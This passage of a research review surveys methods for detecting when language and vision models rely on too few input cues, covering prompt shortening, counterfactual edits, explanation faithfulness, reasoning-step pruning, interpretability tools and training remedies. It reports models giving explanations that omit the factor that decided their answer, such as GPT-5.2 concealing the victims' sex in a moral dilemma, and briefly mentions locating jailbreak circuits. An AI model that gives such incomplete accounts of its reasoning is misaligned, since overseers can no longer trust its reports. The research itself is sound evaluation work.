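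Larger models tolerated more removal, with a correlation of 0.74 between size and the share removed. The researchers also report that a model's family explains 91% of the variation, compared with 54% for size. But each "family" in that analysis is a single model, so the 91% mainly shows that two runs of the same model gave similar results. The study used only one demonstration and two test inputs, so these patterns may not hold for other prompts.

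In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite 60 open-ended prompts, averaging 128 words, instead of deleting parts of them. With the best method, Llama 3.1 8B reduced the prompts to 4% of their length, or about five words. The outputs had an average BERTScore of 0.89. This score compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words, and 1 means a perfect match.

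Five words are unlikely to preserve most of a detailed request. A score of 0.89 may not mean much, because even unrelated English texts often reach 0.8 without rescaling. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can miss nuances, and that a minimal prompt may stop working after a small change to the task. Rewriting is also less suitable for detecting reliance on few cues. The rewriter can add new words, including hints at the answer, so the result isn't a subset of what the first model read.

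### Edits that should change the answer

The tester can check whether the model uses the rest of the prompt when it is there by editing the full prompt so that the correct answer changes. In the question about where the Broncos practised, replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" changes the correct answer from Stanford to San Jose State. The table shows how to interpret the two tests together.

| Answer survives without the team's name | Answer changes when the name changes | Likely explanation |
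|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The model uses the name, but has a default answer without it |
| yes | no | The model ignores the name |
| no | yes | The model needs the name and uses it |
| no | no | The gap disturbs the model, but the choice of name doesn't matter |

Only the second row is good evidence that the model relies on too little of the question. A search that only shortens the prompt can't distinguish it from the first row. The tester also needs a control edit of the same size that should not change the answer, because LLMs sometimes change their answers for no good reason.

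Edits alone aren't enough either, because they miss cues that are sufficient but not necessary, like "lottery" in the spam filter. Pawar and colleagues found that the two kinds of test often give different results. They ranked each model's named factors by how often changing one changed the output, and again by how often keeping only that one preserved it. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 for the advisor task and from 0.38 to 0.87 for the risk task.

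Writing good edits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried having the model write them. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models classify film reviews and sentence pairs, then change each text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

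Because people had already marked the words that justify the correct label in these datasets, Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how many of a model's edits fell on those words without a new human test. Larger models did better on this measure too. When the researchers had the models identify the key words before editing, the edits overlapped more with the human markings but changed the answer less often. So an edit can look more sensible to people while being less accurate about the model.

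*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models can easily edit an input so that their answer changes, but these edits tend to be much larger than necessary. When the edits are meant to be as small as possible, they often don't change the answer. A tester can use a model's edits as suggestions, but has to run each one to see whether the answer changes.

### Having a model search for the exact reason

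In most of these experiments, nobody knows the right explanation. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having language models explain the decisions of a known rule. The rule blocks or allows an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool the agent wants to use and the destination of the data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a computer can check every combination and find all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision. Sufficiency here is the robust kind, meaning that the decision must stay the same whatever values the other features take.

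The models saw one request and the decision, but not the rule. They had 30 turns to try altered requests or check whether a set of features was sufficient. In one case, the rule blocked an agent's request to email credentials to a public website. The exact reason was the tool, the destination and the presence of credentials. Robust sufficiency allows a simple single-pass deletion procedure, which finds this reason in ten checks, one per feature.

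With the tools alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact minimal reason in 58% of 120 cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. When they erred, they usually included one feature too many. Adding an instruction to drop any feature whose removal keeps the decision raised these rates to 75% and 43%. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 50%, mainly because it often broke the required answer format. With the instruction, 94% of its valid answers were correct.

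In a smaller test of 64 cases, changing one feature at a time and listing those that flipped the decision identified the exact reason only 52% of the time. Many decisions had more than one minimal reason, so this result supports combining edits with removal.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 written records of the deletion procedure. They tested it on new cases of the same rule and on three published rules it had not been trained on.

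| Model | Exact, training rule | Sufficient, training rule | Exact, new rules | Sufficient, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% | 25% | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 92% | 98% | 48% | 94% |
| Haiku 4.5 with the instruction | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

On the new rules, the trained model's reasons were still sufficient but often not minimal. It had learned to run ten checks, one for each feature of the training rule, and it ran ten even on a rule with three features. This also looks like a shortcut, since ten was the right number only for the training rule. A second copy, trained on the published rules, gave exact answers 92% of the time on those rules and 28% of the time on the original rule.

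An ordinary program is the better choice for running the search when testing an LLM, because the deletion procedure was right every time and needed no training. A language model is more useful for tasks a program can't do, such as dividing a prompt into meaningful units or writing natural edits.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

Asking a model what it relied on would take much less work, but Pawar and colleagues found that the answers agreed only partly with the measured effects. They tested eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The order in which the models named their three factors had an average correlation with the measured effects of about 0.35 in the advisor task and 0.43 to 0.58 in the risk task. In 58% of the advisor recommendations, at least one unnamed factor had a larger effect than the weakest named one.

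That last figure overstates the problem. It compares the strongest of 15 unnamed factors with the weakest of three named ones, and each measurement came from only three runs, so chance would often put an unnamed factor ahead. Changing the three named factors had nearly the same average effect (0.584) as changing the three strongest unnamed ones (0.561). A model's list is therefore a reasonable place to start, but it is incomplete.

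Free-text explanations are harder to test because they don't divide neatly into features. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, propose a measure called self-consistent sufficiency, or SCSuff. It has four steps:

1. The model answers an input and explains its answer.
2. Given the explanation, the same model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
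3. The model answers these new inputs.
4. The tester compares the new answers with the original one.

If *x* is the original input, *e* the explanation and *y* an answer, the explanation is sufficient when

*p*(*y* | *x*) = average of *p*(*y* | *x′*) over the inputs *x′* that could have explanation *e*

Suppose an LLM holds a bank payment for review, and its explanation is that the payment is large. The explanation is sufficient if the LLM would also hold every other large payment. But if it would let through large payments that the customer has confirmed by phone, whether the explanation counts as sufficient depends on how many of the payments invented to test it are confirmed. Nguyen and colleagues prove in general that if the output varies between inputs with the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another, just like a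 δ-sufficient subset.

One way to choose a distribution of inputs is to have the model write them, so that they reflect what is likely under the model. Its explanations were generally insufficient even on these inputs, which should favour it. SCSuff scores were only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how varied its outputs were. SCSuff agreed with more targeted tests where these were possible, such as planting a hint and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. If a model generates only a narrow range of inputs, it may never produce the cases that would show its explanation to be insufficient.

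Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring whether explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. They took questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and paired each with a real case that differed in at most two features. Other LLMs saw the first model's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the similar one, both with and without its explanation. The measure is

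normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The two results are compatible because an explanation can be informative without being sufficient. "The payment is large" helps predict which payments the model will hold, even though it leaves out the phone confirmation. The omission matters more for detecting reliance on few cues, because an explanation may include sensible evidence but leave out the shortcut that decided the answer.

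Mayne and colleagues found such a case with GPT-5.2. In a moral dilemma about a car, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Its original explanation had omitted the victims' sex, which the swap showed had affected its choice. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models wrongly predicted the answer to a similar case.

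Researchers also disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of their own decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that an LLM has no access to the process that produces its output, so its explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests some self-knowledge. Either way, a tester can treat an explanation that names a cue as a hypothesis and test it by editing that cue.

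Any such test has to penalize length, because an explanation that repeats the whole prompt is trivially sufficient. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that one common way of scoring explanations is highly sensitive to how wordy they are. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) found that much shorter explanations often still led to correct answers, but cutting too much reduced accuracy.

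### Which reasoning steps the answer needs

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, and a tester can look for a minimal sufficient subset of its steps. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call a chain of steps sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To test whether a step is necessary, they replace it with a different one and have a model write the rest of the solution again, *k* times. A checking model then gives each new solution a score *V* for whether it holds up. The estimate is

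necessity of a step ≈ 1 − average *V* over the *k* new solutions

If the solutions still work without the original step, the value is low and the method drops the step. Writing the rest again matters because the later steps of the old solution may repeat what the missing step contained.

On GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems, one version of the method cut the average solution from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and from 113.8 tokens to 26.6. Accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME, a competition with much harder problems, it removed less than 2% of the tokens, so the redundancy was mostly in easy problems.

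The method uses the correct answer to decide which steps to keep, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that shorter reasoning is better in general. For the same reason, it finds the steps that help solve the problem, which may differ from those that led the model to its own answer. A test for reliance on few cues would have to keep the steps that preserve the model's original answer, right or wrong. If the model still gives that answer with every step removed, the written reasoning probably didn't determine it, and the tester should look for the cause in the prompt.

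### Looking inside the model

All these tests change the prompt, and the change may affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. If the model's weights are available, researchers can also examine its internal signals while it processes the original prompt. This can help determine whether a cue that is enough by itself also matters when the rest of the prompt is present, a question that removal leaves open.

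A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal signals as many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each component stands for a recognisable concept. Researchers call these components latents or features, but "latents" avoids confusion with the features of an input. An attribution graph shows how latents contribute to one particular answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that, to build one, researchers replace parts of the model with a similar network of latents, then draw weighted links from the prompt's tokens, through the active latents, to the possible next tokens.

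For the question about the Broncos, a graph might show strong links from the word "practice" to "Stanford" but hardly any from the team's name. This would suggest that the name has little effect on the model's answer, even in the full question. Changing the name in the prompt would test this.

Reading such graphs used to take a lot of manual work, because someone had to group the latents and work out what each group does. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used an LLM to do this instead. On prompts where a model has to find an intermediate answer before it can name a capital, the LLM identified a group for the intermediate answer in 97 of 100 cases. It also labeled 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, and another LLM picked out those worth a person's attention.

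*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole description. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups of latents responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice, and showed that adjusting these groups changes the model's behaviour. These demonstrations concern known computations and a jailbreak. They make it plausible, but don't yet show, that the same methods could reveal shortcuts a model picked up from a dataset.

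Latents can also be misleading. A latent that is active whenever a model reasons may respond only to words common in reasoning, such as "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested for this by inserting such words into other text (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026). They also looked for texts without reasoning that activate a latent, and for paraphrases of reasoning that don't activate it. Their results suggest that many supposed reasoning latents respond to surface cues. The autoencoder can also learn shortcuts of its own, merging general concepts into more specific ones when certain words often occur together (*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, 2026).

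*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises the problem that testing many latents produces false positives. If someone tests 10,000 latents that have no link with wrong answers, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about 500 will seem linked by chance. A latent that looks like a shortcut therefore has to pass a second test on new prompts.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal signals. Nguyen and colleagues found that the signals at the last token can predict which explanations will get the highest and lowest SCSuff scores. A probe might therefore flag incomplete explanations with little compute, because the tester wouldn't have to generate alternative inputs each time. But it wouldn't identify the missing evidence, so the tester would still need to remove and edit parts of the input to find it.

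### A step-by-step protocol

The following procedure combines these methods. Steps 1 to 8 need only the model's answers, so they also work on commercial models.

1. *Choose the prompts.* Use questions for which people know the correct answer and which words determine it. Write some new ones, so that memory can't explain every result.
2. *Measure the variation.* Run each full prompt about ten times and decide which answers count as the same. Set aside prompts whose answers vary a lot.
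3. *Find the default answer.* Remove the whole question, document or image. If the answer stays the same, go straight to step 7.
4. *Shorten the prompt.* Remove sentences first, then words from the sentences that remain. Run each candidate several times, and test the final fragment with fresh runs.
5. *Vary the method.* Repeat the search with a different order of removal and another replacement, such as neutral sentences. A fragment that appears only once may be a product of the method.
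6. *Test the fragment on people.* Have people who know the subject predict the answer from the fragment, and from random fragments of the same length.
7. *Edit the full prompt.* Change the words that should determine the answer and check whether it changes. Make control edits that should have no effect. Then ask the model for its reasons and test those in the same way.
8. *Turn the cue against the model.* If the fragment points to a particular cue, write new prompts in which that cue suggests a wrong answer. Compare the error rate with that on equally difficult prompts without the cue.
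9. *Look inside, if possible.* With access to the weights, check on the original prompts whether the suspected cue contributes to the answer, and whether weakening its internal signal changes the answer.

The case for harmful reliance is strong if people can't answer from the fragment, the model's answers stay the same when the real evidence changes, and the cue leads it to wrong answers in step 8. If the model passes steps 7 and 8, a tiny sufficient fragment probably shows only that the prompt contained more than the model needed.

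## Training methods that make models use more of the input

Developers who find that a model relies on too few cues can try to change how it trains. Larger sufficient subsets alone are weak evidence that the change worked, though researchers often use them to judge it. Temperature scaling, for example, enlarged the subsets of Carter's networks by lowering the networks' confidence, without changing which features they used. The evidence is stronger if people can make more sense of the new subsets, or if the model does better on new data.

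### Averaging several networks

An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained networks. Carter and colleagues averaged the raw scores of five CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, and in one case of all 15 networks they had trained. To reach the same confidence threshold, the ensembles needed more pixels than their members did, and they were also more accurate. With ResNet18, accuracy rose from 95.17% to 96.07% on the test set and from 75.08% to 77.00% on corrupted images.

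The subsets grow because a fragment that is enough for one network is rarely enough for another. With only two labels, a network is 99% confident when one label's raw score leads the other's by about 4.6. If a fragment produces a lead of 10 in one network and no lead in the other four, the average lead is 2, and the ensemble is only 88% confident. To reach 99%, the fragment must also include pixels that the other networks respond to.

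Ensembling doesn't change the member networks, so each may still decide from its own few pixels. Carter and colleagues argue that larger subsets contain more meaning, because their volunteers recognised more images when they saw more pixels. But the volunteers saw pixels chosen with single networks, and five meaningless fragments may still be meaningless when combined. The larger subsets show that one network's quirk is less likely to determine the ensemble's decision, but they don't show that the ensemble uses evidence people would accept.

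### Training with missing pixels

Carter and colleagues applied input dropout during both training and testing, keeping each pixel with a probability of 80% and replacing the others with the average value. The sufficient subsets grew, and accuracy changed as follows.

| Network | Test set | CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% → 91.02% | 83.98% → 81.88% | 69.44% → 75.46% |
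| ResNet18 | 95.17% → 94.15% | 88.89% → 86.28% | 75.08% → 80.35% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% → 91.09% | 86.23% → 81.00% | 74.14% → 80.43% |

Carter and colleagues conjecture that dropout disrupts the spurious patterns behind overinterpretation. The gain on corrupted images could also come from training on damaged images, which should help a network cope with noise. The results in the middle column favour this second explanation, because networks that had learned broader and more reliable evidence should also have done better on new, undamaged photographs, and these networks lost between 2.1 and 5.2 points there. This isn't conclusive, since the missing pixels at test time may have made difficult photographs even harder to classify. Training other networks with noise that hides no pixels would help to separate the two explanations.

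The larger subsets also don't necessarily show that these networks use more of the input. Dropout replaces pixels with the same value as the SIS search, so the networks have already seen partly blank images and may respond to them differently. If dropout also stayed on during the search, each subset would have lost about a fifth of its pixels whenever the network scored it, and would have needed extra pixels to reach the confidence threshold.

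### Rewarding doubt about shortened text

Dropout trains a network to give the right answer when part of the input is missing. Feng and colleagues trained their text models to do the opposite, and to become unsure when too little was left. They ran input reduction on every training example, then trained the finished models further to maximise

Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + λ Σ *H*(*f*(· | *x̃*))

The first sum covers the ordinary examples *x* and rewards a high probability for the correct answer *y*. The second covers the shortened examples *x̃*. *H* is entropy, which is zero when the model gives one answer all the probability and highest when it gives every answer the same probability. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

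| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on full inputs | 77.41% → 78.03% | 85.71% → 85.72% | 61.61% → 61.54% |
| Words left after input reduction | 2.27 → 4.97 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 2.30 → 2.87 |
| Human score on shortened inputs | 31.7 → 51.6 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 40.6 → 51.9 |
| People who preferred them to random words | 53.7% → 62.8% | 47.6% → 55.5% | 61.6% → 61.9% |

The human results for SNLI are averages over its three labels. In the Tesla example, input reduction now stopped at "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can answer, instead of at "did". The model's confidence on the shortened question fell from 0.91 to 0.52.

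This is stronger evidence than the ensemble results because Feng and colleagues repeated the human tests. Longer fragments are easier to understand anyway, but the last row compares them with the same number of random words. On SQuAD and SNLI, people's preference for the model's fragments grew, so the words themselves had become more sensible. On VQA, the preference barely changed, so the higher human score may come mainly from the extra words.

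When Feng and colleagues shortened the examples at random to the same lengths, the extra training didn't improve accuracy or lengthen the fragments. The training apparently has to use the particular fragments that make models overconfident.

However, the models may have learned only to doubt short, ungrammatical questions while processing full ones as before, which is consistent with the unchanged accuracy. Editing full questions, such as by swapping "Broncos" for "Panthers", would test this.

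### Whole-word masking

Li and colleagues propose ensembling and whole-word masking as remedies for the pre-trained models in their study of programming tasks. They suggest ensembling for the same reason as Carter's group. Text encoders often split a word into pieces, and ordinary masking can hide one piece and leave the others visible. Whole-word masking hides every piece, so a model can't use the rest of the word to fill in the missing part.

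The evidence for whole-word masking and ensembling is thin, and none of it comes from a programming task. Li and colleagues tested whole-word masking on QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BERT scored 0.87 with 15% of the text masked, 0.92 with 40% and 0.89 with 80%. Li and colleagues had treated this insensitivity to masking as the sign of overinterpretation, so by their own criterion the problem remained. They argue that masking whole words leaves the text more readable, but that doesn't show that the model uses better evidence. They report larger subsets with ensembling on another general language task.

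### Networks that output a sufficient subset

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train a network to produce a sufficient subset along with its decision. The network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset *S*. The network then processes the input again with the other features replaced. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

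*L* = *L*<sub>pred</sub> + λ*L*<sub>faith</sub> + ξ*L*<sub>card</sub>

- *L*<sub>pred</sub> is the ordinary loss for wrong labels.
- *L*<sub>faith</sub> is high if the decision changes when only *S* keeps its original values.
- *L*<sub>card</sub> is the sum of the feature scores, so it penalises large subsets.

The replacements can be a fixed value, random values, or small changes chosen to disturb the decision as much as possible.

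| Data | Replacement | Subset size | Decisions preserved | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small changes | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| MNIST | random values | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| MNIST | zeros | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small changes | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | small changes | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
| SNLI | placeholder word | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 |

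Finding the smallest subset after training is intractable in the worst case, and the SIS search took more than four minutes per ImageNet photograph in this study. A network trained with this method outputs its subset in a fraction of a millisecond, though training takes about twice as much computation as usual.

But the third part of the loss, *L*<sub>card</sub>, rewards a network that can decide from tiny fragments of the input, whereas entropy training penalises confidence in them. This reward makes sense if the aim is a short explanation, but it could make a model rely even more on a few cues.

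Subset size is also a poor measure here of how much evidence the network needs, because it depends on ξ. As Bassan and colleagues lowered ξ towards zero on MNIST, the subsets approached half the image. They attribute this to the 0.5 cut-off, which selects about half the pixels arbitrarily when nothing pushes the scores down. The type of replacement also matters, because with small changes the value of each pixel outside the subset shifts by at most 0.12, so most of the image stays visible and the network may still be using it.

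Mask leakage is another possibility. With random replacements, the MNIST subsets averaged about five pixels. The same network learns to choose the pixels and to classify from them, so it could encode its decision in which pixels it chooses, as L2X did. Scoring the subsets with EVAL-X would help check for this.

### Removing questions that don't need the image

Developers can also change the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how well models answer video questions without the video, applied the same test to Video-R1-260K, a training set of 263,071 questions about videos and images. They discarded every question that GPT-5 Mini answered correctly from the text alone, which left 69.1% of the set. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on the remaining questions. The table shows average accuracy on three video benchmarks.

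| Frames shown per video | Before this training | Trained on all questions | Trained on filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| 32 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

The headline gain of 6.2 points is the difference between the last two columns at 64 frames. The gain over the original model is only 2.3 points, so most of the 6.2 points comes from avoiding a loss. On benchmark questions that GPT-5 Mini couldn't answer from the text, the filtered model scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than the original, which suggests that it learned to use the videos somewhat better.

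Filtering may not account for the whole difference between the two trained models. The "all questions" column shows scores for Video-R1, an earlier model whose developers also prepared data for a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. That supervised round may have lowered Video-R1's scores, since a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training scored 50.9% at 16 frames, well below the original model. Comparing the filtered model with one trained the same way on a random 69.1% of the questions would isolate the effect of the filter.

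Stricter filtering didn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues used three models to identify questions answerable from text. A version that kept 61.1% of the data scored slightly higher, at 57.0% with 16 frames, while a stricter version that kept 56.2% scored 55.7%.

### Shortcuts that appear after filtering

A filter removes questions that a model can already answer from the text, but further training can teach the model new cues. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* that this effect can be large. Their questions ask what happens in a short clip, such as whether something moves left or right. They removed each question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly three times in a row without the video, with the options reordered each time. They then trained the model on the remaining questions and tested it on similar ones and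 on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and wording.

| Model | Similar questions, with video | Without video | Perception Test, with video | Without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1% | 19.3% | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary training | 89.6% | 49.8% | 61.1% | 38.3% |
| VETO | 89.2% | 25.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

After ordinary training, the model answered 49.8% of the similar questions correctly without the video, although the filter had removed the ones it could answer that way before. Some rise is expected, because the filter selects questions the model guessed wrong, and different guesses will move the score back towards chance. But the score rose far above chance. Changing the order of the options during training made almost no difference, so Shin and colleagues conclude that the remaining cue lies in the wording of the options. On Perception Test, training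 raised only the accuracy without video.

Their remedy, VETO, restricts the changes that training can make. Training adds a change Δ*W* to each of the model's weight matrices *W*. Shin and colleagues first give the model some questions without videos and record its internal signals. They find the main directions in which these signals vary, enough to cover 95% of their strength, and collect them in a matrix *U*. After every training step, they replace

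Δ*W* with Δ*W*(*I* − *UU*<sup>T</sup>)

where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the change that would act on those directions, so each matrix responds to them as it did before training. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. Blocking the same number of random directions had almost no effect, which shows that the choice of directions matters.

Low accuracy without the video is partly built into the method, since the blocked directions come from inputs without videos, so the results with video are more informative. On six benchmarks not used in training, VETO beat ordinary training by 1.5 to 3.4 points. On Perception Test without the video, the spread of probability over the options was 81% of its maximum with VETO and 33% with ordinary training. With the video, it fell to 18% and 14%. The VETO model's uncertainty therefore stays high until it has the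 video, which is what Feng's group wanted from their text models. All the tests used multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the method works for free-form answers.

### Text-only language models

For models that only read text, the comparable evidence is much weaker. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on three artificial tasks. In one, the model decides whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. Of the training examples, 70% followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. On test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy across the tasks was 19.4% after ordinary training. It rose to 54.6% when the researchers removed examples that the model answered with more than 90% confidence early in training.

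Their own method reached 87.9%. It compares how each training example would change the model's weights with how a separate validation set would change them. It reduces the influence of examples that would push the weights in a different direction, and of examples whose effect comes mainly from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps. However, all 500 validation examples followed the true rule, so the method had information about the right answer that the simple filter lacked. The model had 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small modern language model, so the result may not hold for larger models.

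Studies of full-size language models have filtered text in similar ways for other purposes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed 405 questions (31.81%) from a multiple-choice biology test because three models had all answered them without seeing the question. This improves the test but doesn't change how a model trains. *OpenThoughts* (2025) filtered training questions, keeping the most difficult ones for code and those that drew the longest answers for mathematics. This raised average scores by 6% for code and 4% for mathematics compared with random selection. But *OpenThoughts* didn't select questions by whether a model could answer them from part of the text, and a difficult question may still contain a shortcut.

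The missing experiment would compare training on a filtered set of questions with training on a random selection of the same size. The filter would remove questions that a language model can answer from the options alone or after the decisive sentence is deleted. The experiment would also need to repeat the partial-input test after training, because Shin's results show that a model can learn new shortcuts from data that passed the filter.
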